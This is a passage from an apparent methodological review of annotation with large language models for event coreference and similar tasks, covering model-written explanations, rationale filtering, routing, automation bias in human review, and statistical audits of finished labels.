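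With the experts' labels and explanations, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the crowd votes fell from 0.259 to 0.235 for Llama 3 and from 0.433 to 0.245 for Mixtral, another open model. Assigning each label a probability of one third gave 0.364. The four experts' vote shares on their own gave 3.604, mainly because this measure penalises zeros so heavily. The gap was much smaller on the Jensen-Shannon distance, where the experts' shares scored 0.282 and Llama 3 with their explanations scored 0.247.

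For Llama 3, most of the gain seems to have come from the labels. Explanations that didn't state the expert's label reduced the divergence only from 0.259 to 0.255. Mixtral benefited from the explanations themselves as well.

Being close to the human votes on average didn't guarantee good training data. When the models read one labelled explanation at a time, their divergences from the votes were almost equal, at 0.243 for Llama 3 and 0.245 for Mixtral. But a RoBERTa student reached an F1 of 0.620 after training on Llama 3's distributions and 0.565 after training on Mixtral's. The two models did differ in distance correlation, which measures whether items that differ a lot in the human votes also differ a lot in the model's distributions, with 0.81 for Llama 3 and 0.72 for Mixtral. A team training on such labels should check distance correlation as well as average divergence.

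Expert explanations are expensive, so *A Rose by Any Other Name* tests whether a model can write them. For each item, the model listed every explanation it could think of for each label. The researchers then used the four experts' labels to choose among them. If three experts had chosen "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) and one had chosen "neutral", the prompt got three model explanations for entailment and one for neutral. These are the divergences from the 100 crowd votes:

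| Added to the prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Human labels with human explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| Human labels with model explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| One model explanation for each label, without human labels | 0.295 | 0.252 |

The model's explanations worked about as well as the experts'. This is good evidence that a project with a few human labels per item doesn't need to pay people to explain them. The model's explanations also worked on MNLI, which has five crowd labels per item but no explanations. Without human labels, however, GPT-4o improved only slightly and Llama 3 got worse. When each label has one argument, all three look equally well supported.

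The explanations' content did matter, because Llama 3's results got clearly worse when the researchers replaced them with explanations for other items that had the same labels. Nath and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of control. However, an irrelevant explanation may confuse a model more than no explanation would, so the control doesn't show how much the explanations add. A prompt with the four labels alone would show that, but the main comparisons don't include one.

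The measured reduction in human work comes from having the model write the explanations and from collecting four votes per item instead of 100. People still have to label every item. The method would also be more cumbersome for coreference, where a mention may have ten candidates instead of three labels and the model would have to write reasons supporting each one.

### Reasons without human labels

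Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this dependence in *Threading the Needle*, a study from the same research group. They point out that a model asked to defend an implausible label may invent reasons, and that explaining each label separately leaves out any comparison between the labels. They therefore take reasons from what a reasoning model writes before it answers. In one example, Ash has retaken a failed test and passed, and the model must decide whether Ash feels relieved, accomplished or proud. It considers all three before choosing "accomplished", so its reasoning already contains an argument for each.

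A second model extracts the statements for and against each option, and a program replaces each one with the closest matching passage of the original reasoning. This removes anything the second model paraphrased or invented. Chen and colleagues then gave the supporting statements to a small model and compared its ranking of the labels with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On 500 inference items, with Qwen2.5-7B as the small model, tau was 0.50 without explanations, 0.61 with statements from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.74 with human explanations.

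The extracted reasons therefore gave a little under half the improvement that human explanations gave, with no human labels in the prompt. This is promising for projects that only need to identify the most plausible readings. The distributions improved much less, with the divergence falling only from 1.00 to 0.95.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the reference label with the model's own majority answer. The model solves each problem several times, and the researchers keep a solution that reached the most common answer. The model then learns from this solution as if it were correct. For coreference, the teacher could judge each pair ten times and keep a rationale that led to the majority label. The rationale would come before the label, and no human would have to supply the label. However, majority voting does not remove the model's systematic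 errors. On GVC, LLaMA 2 tended to link separate shootings, and ten attempts would probably have produced the same wrong link with a well-argued rationale. A stronger teacher should make fewer such mistakes.

### Filtering rationales

Nath and colleagues suggest filtering out poor rationales with a small critic model trained on a sample written by skilled annotators. Some automatic filter is necessary at this scale, because reading the 41,334 ECB+ rationales at one minute each would take a person almost 700 hours.

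Many filters for rationales rely on the correct answer. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) selects rationales first by whether the teacher's prediction was correct, then by diversity and difficulty. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a stricter filter that keeps a rationale only if the student reaches the correct answer after reading it. It also drops problems that the student already solves every time. Both filters can improve the training data, but they don't reduce the amount of labelling because they need reference labels for the items they select.

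A correct answer is also weak evidence of a sound reason. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of models trained on medical reasoning, found that their answers improved while their written reasoning got worse. The reasoning was noisier even when the answers were right both before and after training. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), on about 70% of questions most raters preferred the rationales of a model trained for quality, and on 23% most preferred those of a model trained only on rationales with correct answers. For coreference, filtering by label would presumably have kept the Stockton rationale, despite its invented shared fact, because the teacher already had the label.

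Other filters score the rationale itself. *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (2025), on detecting mental disorders from online posts, describes keeping only the highest-scoring of several rationales for each post. *QCRD* (2024) describes a separate scoring model trained on examples of good and bad rationales, much like the critic that Nath and colleagues propose.

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had models score their own explanations. They asked four models to explain each possible label for 500 inference items and allowed them to decline if a label made no sense. Three of the models justified all three labels on every item, and the fourth justified an average of 2.87 labels per item, whereas human experts had explained only 1.76. Shi and colleagues' incoherent rationales may sometimes expose a wrong label, but these results show that a model's having explained a label is almost no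 evidence that the label is reasonable.

Each model then scored its explanations from 0 to 1. Scores averaged between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on the model, when it rated explanations one at a time. Rating all its explanations for an item together lowered the averages to between 0.50 and 0.73 and made the scores vary more. Zuo and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident when it has no alternatives to compare. Discarding low-scoring explanations generally brought the label distributions closer to the 100 crowd votes, especially for the larger models, until the cut-off passed about 0.8 and began to remove valid minority readings. A team would need human votes on a sample of items to find the right cut-off for its task.

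Human judgement isn't always a better filter. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, one annotator reviewed 1,581 model explanations and marked which were faithful to the text and gave relevant support for a label. Llama 3 matched the crowd votes slightly better with the rejected explanations (a divergence of about 0.238) than with the approved ones (about 0.241). The difference is too small to justify using bad explanations, but the rejected ones were also more varied. A single reviewer who keeps only the arguments they find convincing may remove the readings that a soft label should preserve.

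## Sharing the work between people and the model

Annotators' time is usually the most expensive part of an annotation project, so a team has to decide which items people look at and whether they see the model's answer first. The model can suggest a label for every item, and people can correct its suggestions. It can also label the easy items alone and pass the hard ones to people, which researchers call routing. Or people can label everything first and use the model only to flag doubtful labels.

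### When a suggestion saves time

Suppose an annotator takes 60 seconds to label an item unaided, 35 seconds to read and accept a suggestion, and 75 seconds to reject one and replace it (these are made-up figures). Rejecting takes longer than working alone because the annotator has read the suggestion as well as the item. If the annotator accepts 60% of the suggestions, the average is $0.6 \times 35 + 0.4 \times 75 = 51$ seconds, a saving of 15%. The acceptance rate at which suggestions neither save nor cost time is

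$$a^* = \frac{t_{\text{reject}} - t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{reject}} - t_{\text{accept}}} = \frac{75 - 60}{75 - 35} = 37.5\%$$

Below 37.5%, the annotator would finish sooner without the model.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to accept a suggestion. If a proper check takes 50 seconds because the annotator has to read both articles, the break-even rate rises to 60% and the time saving in the example disappears. The annotator can get the saving back by checking less carefully, but the formula counts a wrongly accepted suggestion as a success, so a team has to measure accuracy as well as time.

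*AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling opinions about particular features of a product or service, describes a sound way to measure how suggestions affect labelling time. Eight experienced annotators each worked one session with suggestions and one without, on separate days. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and the texts used in each, so that the effects of practice or easier texts would not be mistaken for an effect of the suggestions.

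### The Global Terrorism Database

The most realistic test on event coreference comes from Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*. They worked with the staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who use news reports to record attacks around the world. The staff first group articles about the same attack into event sets, then fill in a form about each attack. The main model was GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024, so the results are a weak guide to what current models can do.

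For the grouping step, experts sorted 500 articles from February 2022 into 371 event sets. The database's existing software finds similar articles with TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. Gu and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Expert sets reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method (TF-IDF) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 12 |
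| GPT-4o mini compares pairs of articles | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 105 |
| The same, after splitting articles by event | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 203 |
| Similarity of the articles' encodings | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 66 |
| Clustering with model-written summaries (best version) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 85 |

Splitting the articles made the largest difference, because many were digests that reported several unrelated attacks. Comparing encodings gave nearly the same F1 with much higher precision, but the researchers preferred the method with higher recall. That makes sense if people will correct the result, since it's easier to remove a stray article than to find a missing one. Even the best method left 168 of the 371 sets for an expert to fix, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of articles. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model is far from replacing experts at this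 step.

They were more positive about the second step, in which experts coded nine variables for 212 event sets, including the country, the target, the type of attack and the numbers killed and wounded. Experts who saw the model's suggestions took 25% less time. They adopted about 60% of the suggestions, ranging from 92% for the country to 40% for the exact location. In the made-up example, accepting 60% of the suggestions reduced the time by only 15%. If each rejection took 75 seconds, each acceptance would have to take 25 seconds to reduce the time by 25%.

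The effect on quality is less clear. Experts agreed with each other more when they had suggestions, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions helped. But people who see the same suggestions will tend to agree more even if the suggestions are wrong. A better sign is that experts matched the model's answer over 55% of the time without seeing it, about as often as separate teams of people matched each other. The adoption rate of 60% isn't much higher, so these experts may mostly have accepted answers they would have given anyway.

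Missing information was a serious weakness. In 726 cases the articles didn't contain the answer, so the correct entry was "not available". Eight other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, entered this for between 3% and 39% of these cases and supplied a value in the rest. An invented death toll takes a lot of work to catch, because the expert has to search every article to confirm that the number isn't there. Only about half of the models' "not available" answers were correct.

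Some of the other errors came from the prompt, a one-line question that left out the codebook's definitions. For example, the database classifies an assassination carried out with explosives as an assassination, but the model often labelled it a bombing. Adding the definitions significantly improved the answers for six of the nine variables.

### Suggesting likely event pairs

A program can also help without proposing a label. Ahmed and colleagues used one to rank the existing clusters by how likely each was to match a new event mention. The annotator looks at the top $k$ candidates one at a time and stops at the first match. In the *Doctor Who* example, an annotator placing the new mention "replace" might first see "replacing" and reject it, then see "stepped into" and accept it, which takes two comparisons.

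Effort is the total number of comparisons, and recall is the percentage of true links that the program's candidates include. Showing more candidates raises both. A team can try values of $k$ from 2 to 20 and plot recall against effort to see how much extra work another percentage point of recall would take.

Ahmed and colleagues found a setting that reached 97% recall. On ECB+, a ranking model trained for event coreference needed about half as many comparisons as a general measure of text similarity to reach 95% recall. On the Gun Violence Corpus, the two needed a similar number. The researchers suspect that the trained model works best on data like its training data. Results on a new subject are therefore likely to be closer to those on the Gun Violence Corpus.

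The simulations on ECB+ took at most about 18,000 comparisons, while the test portion has about 100,000 pairs of mentions within topics. Only part of this saving comes from the ranking, because comparing mentions with clusters and stopping at the first match would save work even if the candidates came in random order. Ranked lists still needed far fewer comparisons than random ones.

Reference labels, not people, supplied every decision, so the simulation did not include annotator fatigue or mistakes. Comparisons also vary in how long they take. Rejecting a football match as a candidate for a shooting takes a moment, while comparing two shootings on the same street may take several minutes.

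The missing 3% of links are unlikely to be random. The program drops any true match that it ranks below the cut-off, which is most likely when two reports describe the same event in different words. The annotator then starts a new cluster and has no reason to suspect an error. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the finished corpus may be biased towards the model that made the suggestions, especially when $k$ is small.

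### How far suggestions shift labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without judging it independently. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much suggestions change people's labels in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 quotes from community discussions in New York. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's labels as text or already highlighted on the screen. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the crowd had also given:

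| Annotators required to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident when they had suggestions. They failed simple test questions about as often as unaided workers did, so reduced attention alone doesn't explain the shift.

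The changed labels greatly affected later results. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A team that tests a model on labels people made with that model's help will therefore overrate it. The findings about the community also changed. Workers found "basing decisions on data" in four quotes without suggestions and in 19 with them.

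The suggestions clearly made the votes less independent, which matters if the votes are to become soft labels. Five people who follow the same suggestion produce a vote share of 1.0 on an item that might otherwise have split three to two. None of this proves that the labels got worse, because agreement among unaided workers was low to medium, there was no expert standard, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that hurried people missed.

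*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people labelled when they saw no model output, the model's label, or its label and an explanation. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, the research lab behind the study, people were most accurate on natural language inference when they saw both the label and the explanation. On stance detection, accuracy did not differ significantly.

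These averages combine two opposite effects. More help made people more accurate when the model was right, but seeing its label made them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the explanation to a wrong label made no difference, so the explanations didn't help people notice the model's mistakes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes annotators will use written explanations to catch errors.

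People also catch some kinds of mistake much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Workers corrected 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the annotation rules. Under the OntoNotes rules for coreference, linking two generic uses of "cataract surgery" would be an error of this last kind.

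Many workers hadn't mastered the rules, so automation bias can't explain all of the errors. On one table the suggestion was correct, but workers needed to know the rules to see why, and only 21% accepted it. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

Workers rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the right value after each rejection. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% when they didn't have to type anything. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong. Among workers who had answered an earlier survey, those who were sceptical of AI did better because they overlooked fewer of its errors.

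One possible remedy is to make agreeing with the model take as much effort as disagreeing. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a tool whose reviewers see the model's label but must choose one from the full list instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This may stop people from clicking "approve" out of habit, but it probably isn't enough, because many of Schroeder and colleagues' workers also had to select every label themselves and still followed GPT-4.

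Estimates of automation bias depend on whose labels count as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that people wrongly went along with an AI in 15.6% of trials, judged by the original labels for 50 medical images. The rate was 7.8% when judged by an independent radiologist standard on the 27 unambiguous images. Slightly over half of this drop came from leaving out the ambiguous images and the rest from changing the reference labels. In every remaining case of wrong agreement, the AI had missed a real abnormality and the person agreed that nothing was there. Missing coreference links may be similarly hard to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts the annotator to look for them.

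### Passing hard items to people

With routing, people never see the items that the model labels alone. The simplest way to choose those items is by the model's confidence. The team sorts a pilot sample by the probability of the top label and checks how accurate the labels are above different cut-offs. Suppose the model gives its top label a probability above 0.9 for 800 of 1,000 pairs of events, and the team estimates from the pilot that 97% of those labels are right. People then label the other 200 pairs, and about 24 errors remain in the model's 800. With a cut-off of 0.95, the model might label only 600 pairs at 99% accuracy, which leaves about six errors but doubles the number people label to 400.

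When the model labels the easy items and people label the hard ones, the share of items the model labels is larger than the share of time it saves, because hard items take people longer. If people need 120 seconds for each of the 200 hard pairs and 45 seconds for each of the 800 easy ones, labelling everything by hand takes 60,000 seconds, of which the hard pairs take 24,000. The model therefore labels 80% of the pairs but saves 60% of the time.

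The model's raw confidence is often a poor guide to whether a label is correct, so Wang, Kim and colleagues trained a separate program, the verifier, to score each of the model's labels. People then relabel the items with the lowest scores. The verifier uses 150 features of the text, the label and the model's explanation, such as how readable the text is and whether the explanation is enough to support the label. Its scores were better at identifying wrong labels than the model's own probabilities.

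The model is most likely to be wrong on these items, and in the same study, wrong suggestions made people less accurate. A project that uses routing should therefore probably hide the model's label from the people who label the hard items.

Another rule passes on items that divide several models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, measured disagreement on an item $u$ as

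$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $p_c$ is the share of them that chose label $c$. With six models, $D$ is 0 if they all agree, 0.25 if one differs, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels and 1 if all six choose different labels. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether two events are the same, it can never exceed 0.39, so a cut-off has to suit the number of labels.

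Their task was to classify what mathematics tutors say to students, using 29 labels plus "none". Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the codebook. The researchers chose 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, covering as many competing labels as possible. Two experts each labelled 60 of them and wrote down their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook, and the six models applied it to 4,032 new remarks.

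| Codebook | Time per expert on the revision | Accuracy of the models' combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes (better version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised the codebook themselves | six months of part-time work | 57.8% |

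Turning each expert decision into a rule uses expert time efficiently because the models can apply that rule to thousands of items. Experts helped a lot when they made their own judgements but barely helped when they reviewed a model's proposed changes, which fits the evidence on automation bias.

The comparison with six months of work makes the short methods look better than they are. The same two experts had just spent those months learning the material, so newcomers probably couldn't match their results in three hours. The researchers also didn't have the experts label 120 randomly chosen remarks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from targeting disagreement. Even with the best codebook, about a third of the labels were wrong.

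Confidence and disagreement don't reveal errors that models share. Suppose six models each wrongly link 10% of pairs like the two Baltimore shootings. If their errors were independent, all six would be wrong together on about one pair in a million. If similar wording misleads them all, they could be wrong together on nearly one pair in ten. Every model would give the link a high probability, so the pair would never reach a person. Shared errors are a realistic concern because 32 models can be equivalent to only about two independent judges.

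Models can make many errors even where they disagree little, as results from He and colleagues show. They divided the labels into three groups by how much the models tended to disagree when using them. In the low-disagreement group, the models' F1 was 0.66 with the early codebook and only 0.73 with the best one. The models did disagree on some of the individual remarks they got wrong, so a rule that checks disagreement item by item would catch some of those errors. But a team can't assume that labels are right because the models agree.

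### Labelling first and checking afterwards

Another way to protect people's judgement is to have them label an item before they see the model's answer. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) had 18 people label at least 25 posts each as relevant or irrelevant to a topic, then look at labels from an older GPT model. The participants changed only 16% of their own labels that the model disagreed with.

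That is a much smaller shift than Schroeder and colleagues found, but the two results aren't comparable. Participants chose their own topics and criteria, most wrote only one simple prompt, and many used GPT-3.5. People plausibly defend a judgement they have already made, but no group saw the suggestions first, so this study doesn't show that the order caused them to. They may also hold on to their own mistakes for the same reason.

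A single annotator who labels each item before seeing the model's label saves no time. This method can still save work in a project that would otherwise pay two people to label everything. At 60 seconds per item, two people need about 33 hours in total to label 1,000 items, and one person needs about 17. If the model disagrees with that person on 20% of the items and each takes another minute to review, the total is 20 hours, a saving of 40%. However, the project loses the second person's votes, so the method suits hard labels better than vote shares.

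Teams can use the same method to repair labels they already have. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) started with about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages. People had labelled them inconsistently for what each text reveals about the speaker, such as age or diet. Relabelling all of them would have cost too much, so the researchers had a model label a portion using clearer rules, then built a smaller set with about twice as many disagreements as agreements between the model and the old labels. One trained annotator per language relabelled this set, and a senior expert checked some of the cases. To limit the model's influence, the annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered its output.

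Many of the changes came from different rules rather than careless mistakes. Under the revised rules, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as evidence that the speaker is vegetarian. Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels for the speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. When the flagged items follow a pattern like this, the team should fix the codebook before correcting individual labels.

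Flags are more reliable when the model is confident. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when models were more than 95% confident that an existing label was wrong, it was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Those items are worth an expert's time. If 10% of a corpus is mislabelled, an expert would find about ten errors in 100 random items, but at least 67 in 100 items flagged this way. Replacing the flagged labels automatically, however, could introduce errors into up to a third of them.

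A flagged label on an ambiguous item may be a reasonable minority reading, and Zuo and colleagues note that such readings are hard to tell from errors. Gao and colleagues kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. A project that wants soft labels could follow the same rule and keep both readings when an expert finds both defensible.

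## Checking the finished labels

Even after a successful pilot, the team has to find out how many labels in the finished corpus are wrong, because some texts may have been harder than those in the pilot and annotators may have accepted bad suggestions. Teams usually do this with an audit, in which people relabel a fresh sample of the corpus.

Many published studies do little to check their finished labels. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, went through 2,143 papers from leading journals and found 27 that had used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. The papers reported no check for eight of these tasks. For 39, they reported comparing the model's output with an existing standard, which was human labels or survey answers in 30 cases. Some samples were tiny. In one case, people had labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. If a model gets five of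 50 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, and a category that makes up 1% of the posts has a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample. Desai and colleagues counted only what the papers reported, so some researchers may have checked more than they wrote down.

Labels made without human annotators often contain errors. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) covers 293 papers on text datasets labelled this way, all from 2022 or earlier. People had checked the data in only 16 of them. Ten of those 16 papers gave an error rate, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6% and averaged 8.9%.

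### Designing the audit

A sound audit has five steps:

1. Draw items at random from the finished corpus, leaving out any that helped to write or tune the prompt.
2. Have at least two people label them from the codebook without seeing the model's labels.
3. Settle disagreements, and record the items on which two readings remain defensible.
4. Estimate the error rate for the whole corpus and for each type of item.
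5. Accept, repair or reject the labels, using limits set before the audit began.

Accuracy measured on the items used for tuning overstates how well the prompt works, because the team chose the prompt that did best on them. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 100 items and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 86% by luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends using 10–20% of the human-labelled items to write prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and the remaining 20–30% for the final test.

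Seeing the model's labels first would bias the auditors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, suggestions inflated the model's F1 by up to 0.56 on some labels.

The way a team settles disagreements can greatly change the measured error rate. For *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests of how well models assess their own abilities, one of the researchers labelled 420 items without seeing the automatic scores. The researcher disagreed with 42 of the automatic labels, but decided on review that only one was a genuine labelling error. The others were ambiguous items or cases in which a program had misread the model's answer. The error rate is therefore 10% if every disagreement counts, or 0.2% if only the genuine labelling error does. A team that plans to use the labels should count the misread answers too, because they leave wrong labels in the corpus. Someone who didn't build the system should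 settle the disagreements, without knowing which label came from the model.

### How many labels to check

If auditors find 20 errors in 400 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 7.6% by the exact method. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend this method in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* because simpler formulas can be inaccurate when errors are rare. If auditors check only 100 labels from a batch of 1,000, the margin around a 5% error rate is about four percentage points either way.

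A team can work out roughly how many labels it needs from

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected error rate, $m$ is the margin it can accept and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For *IncompeBench* (2026), a collection for testing music search, the researchers used the most cautious value of $p$, 0.5, and a margin of five points, which gives 385 items. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends a margin of one point. At an expected error rate of 4%, that takes about 1,475 items, or 1,139 if the whole corpus has only 5,000. At the pace of Hartmann's annotators, who needed one or two hours per 100 items, two people would spend 8 to 16 hours in total on an audit of 400.

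A team that only needs to know whether a batch is good enough can check fewer labels. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The team might check 300 labels and accept the batch if at most ten are wrong. A batch with 2% errors would then pass about 96% of the time, and a batch with 5% errors about 11% of the time. Checking labels one by one and stopping once the result is clear can reduce the number further. Klie and colleagues simulated this on news sentences with names marked, where 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. With 3% as the unacceptable error rate, auditors would have needed to read 92 sentences on average, compared with at least 803 to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point.

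An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance. A team that checks the result after every 50 labels and stops when it likes the answer will tend to stop when chance has made the result look better than it is. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that stay valid however often the team checks. The method also allows the team to send some kinds of item to people more often, as long as the chance of choosing an item doesn't depend on its unknown human label.

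### Errors concentrated in hard items

Suppose a random sample of 400 items contains 20 label errors, an overall error rate of 5%, and all 20 fall in the hardest tenth of the items. The sample has about 40 such items, so the error rate among them is about 50%, with an interval of roughly 35% to 65%. The overall rate would badly mislead anyone who wanted to study those items.

To measure the hard group better, auditors could check 200 hard items and 200 easy ones. If they found 100 errors, all in the hard group, the raw error rate would be 25%, which is far too high for the corpus. They correct this by weighting each group by its share of the corpus, $\pi_j$:

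$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_j \pi_j \hat{\theta}_j = 0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.05$$

The interval for the hard group narrows to about 43% to 57%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this approach on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The weighted estimate was accurate even though models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated, because the confidence was only used to group the answers and the auditors sampled at random within each group. Checking the same number of answers from every group wasted effort on very small groups. With 200 checks, this method gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, compared with 2.5 when the number checked was proportional to group size.

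The overall estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to $\pi_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, where $\pi_j$ is the group's share of the labels and $p_j$ is its expected error rate. If a team expects errors in half of the hard tenth and in 1% of the rest, it should use about 36% of its checks on the hard tenth.

In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), two researchers checked 293 randomly chosen records and another 25 on which the model had reported low confidence, but they used only the random ones to estimate the error rate. They agreed with about 96% of the labels the model gave, but it had given only 84% of the labels it should have. Auditors who only approve or reject existing labels would not notice the missing ones. Both figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers saw the model's labels and reasons.

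A second model can't easily replace the human auditors. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, then calculated how many human labels it would take to measure and correct each judge's errors. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model would have needed fewer human labels than a direct audit on the text questions, and none would have on questions with images. A judge that accepts almost everything looks accurate when most answers are right. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 91.5% of the time, but by Choi and colleagues' formula the team would need more than twice as many human labels as in a direct audit.

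### Links, clusters and documents

In coreference, a high share of correct links can hide a serious error. Suppose a text mentions two people five times each, and the model makes one decision per mention. It wrongly links the first mention of the second person to the first person's cluster, then correctly links the second person's later mentions to that first one. Nine of the ten decisions are correct, but the two clusters have merged, which adds $5 \times 5 = 25$ false pairs to the 20 true ones. B-cubed precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Accuracy over all pairs is even more misleading, because in a document with 100 mentions and 4,950 pairs, this merger would leave 99.5% of the pairs correct.

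Auditors should therefore check the labels at three levels:

| Level | What auditors do | Errors they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Read both mentions in context, and look for an earlier match for mentions that started a new cluster | False links and missed links |
| Clusters | Read every mention in a sampled cluster, with large clusters as a separate group | Two entities merged into one, or one entity split in two |
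| Documents | Annotate whole documents from scratch and compare the results using B-cubed | Missed mentions, and errors that build up over a long text |

Links within a document also depend on one another, so 400 links from a few documents give a less precise estimate of the error rate than 400 independent ones. Suppose the auditors check 20 links in each of 20 documents and the correlation between errors in the same document is 0.1. By the formula for correlated judges, the sample is equivalent to $400/(1 + 19 \times 0.1)$, or about 138 independent links. If 5% of the sampled links are wrong, the confidence interval widens to about 2.4% to 10%. Klie and colleagues advise sampling at least whole sentences when annotators mark names, because labels in the same sentence can affect each other. For coreference, the same reasoning supports sampling whole documents, or whole sets of related articles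 if the links cross documents.

### Repairing the labels

If the error rate is too high, the remedy depends on whether the errors form a pattern. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model and experts scored how specific students' goals were, from 0 to 2. In a sample of ten conversations, the model matched the experts on three and scored one point too high on the other seven. Its written reasons showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which the codebook treated as separate qualities. A clearer prompt can fix this kind of error. In the *IncompeBench* audit, the most common error was labelling an irrelevant song as slightly relevant. A team could correct those errors by rechecking only the songs labelled "slightly relevant".

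After changing a rule, the team should relabel every item of the affected type and audit a new sample. If the errors have no pattern, better instructions probably won't help much, so the team has to use a better model, have people label the worst group or reject the batch.

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, separate four sources of measurement error, which can help a team decide what to fix:

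- **The codebook.** Revising it over several rounds raised GPT-4o's kappa with people by 0.1 to 0.5 over a codebook written in one go. Part of this gain was built in, because the human labels came from people who used the revised codebook.
- **The human reference labels.** Three assistants who had helped to write the codebook reached a kappa of 0.61 when sorting customer service messages by intent. Three others who had only read it reached 0.23.
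- **The prompt.** Putting the codebook in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, worked slightly better than putting it in the user's message, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **The model.** No model was best on every task.

Agreement can rise without any improvement in accuracy if the model and the people make the same mistakes. Cheng and colleagues express this as

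$$A_R = a\,A_T + b + J$$

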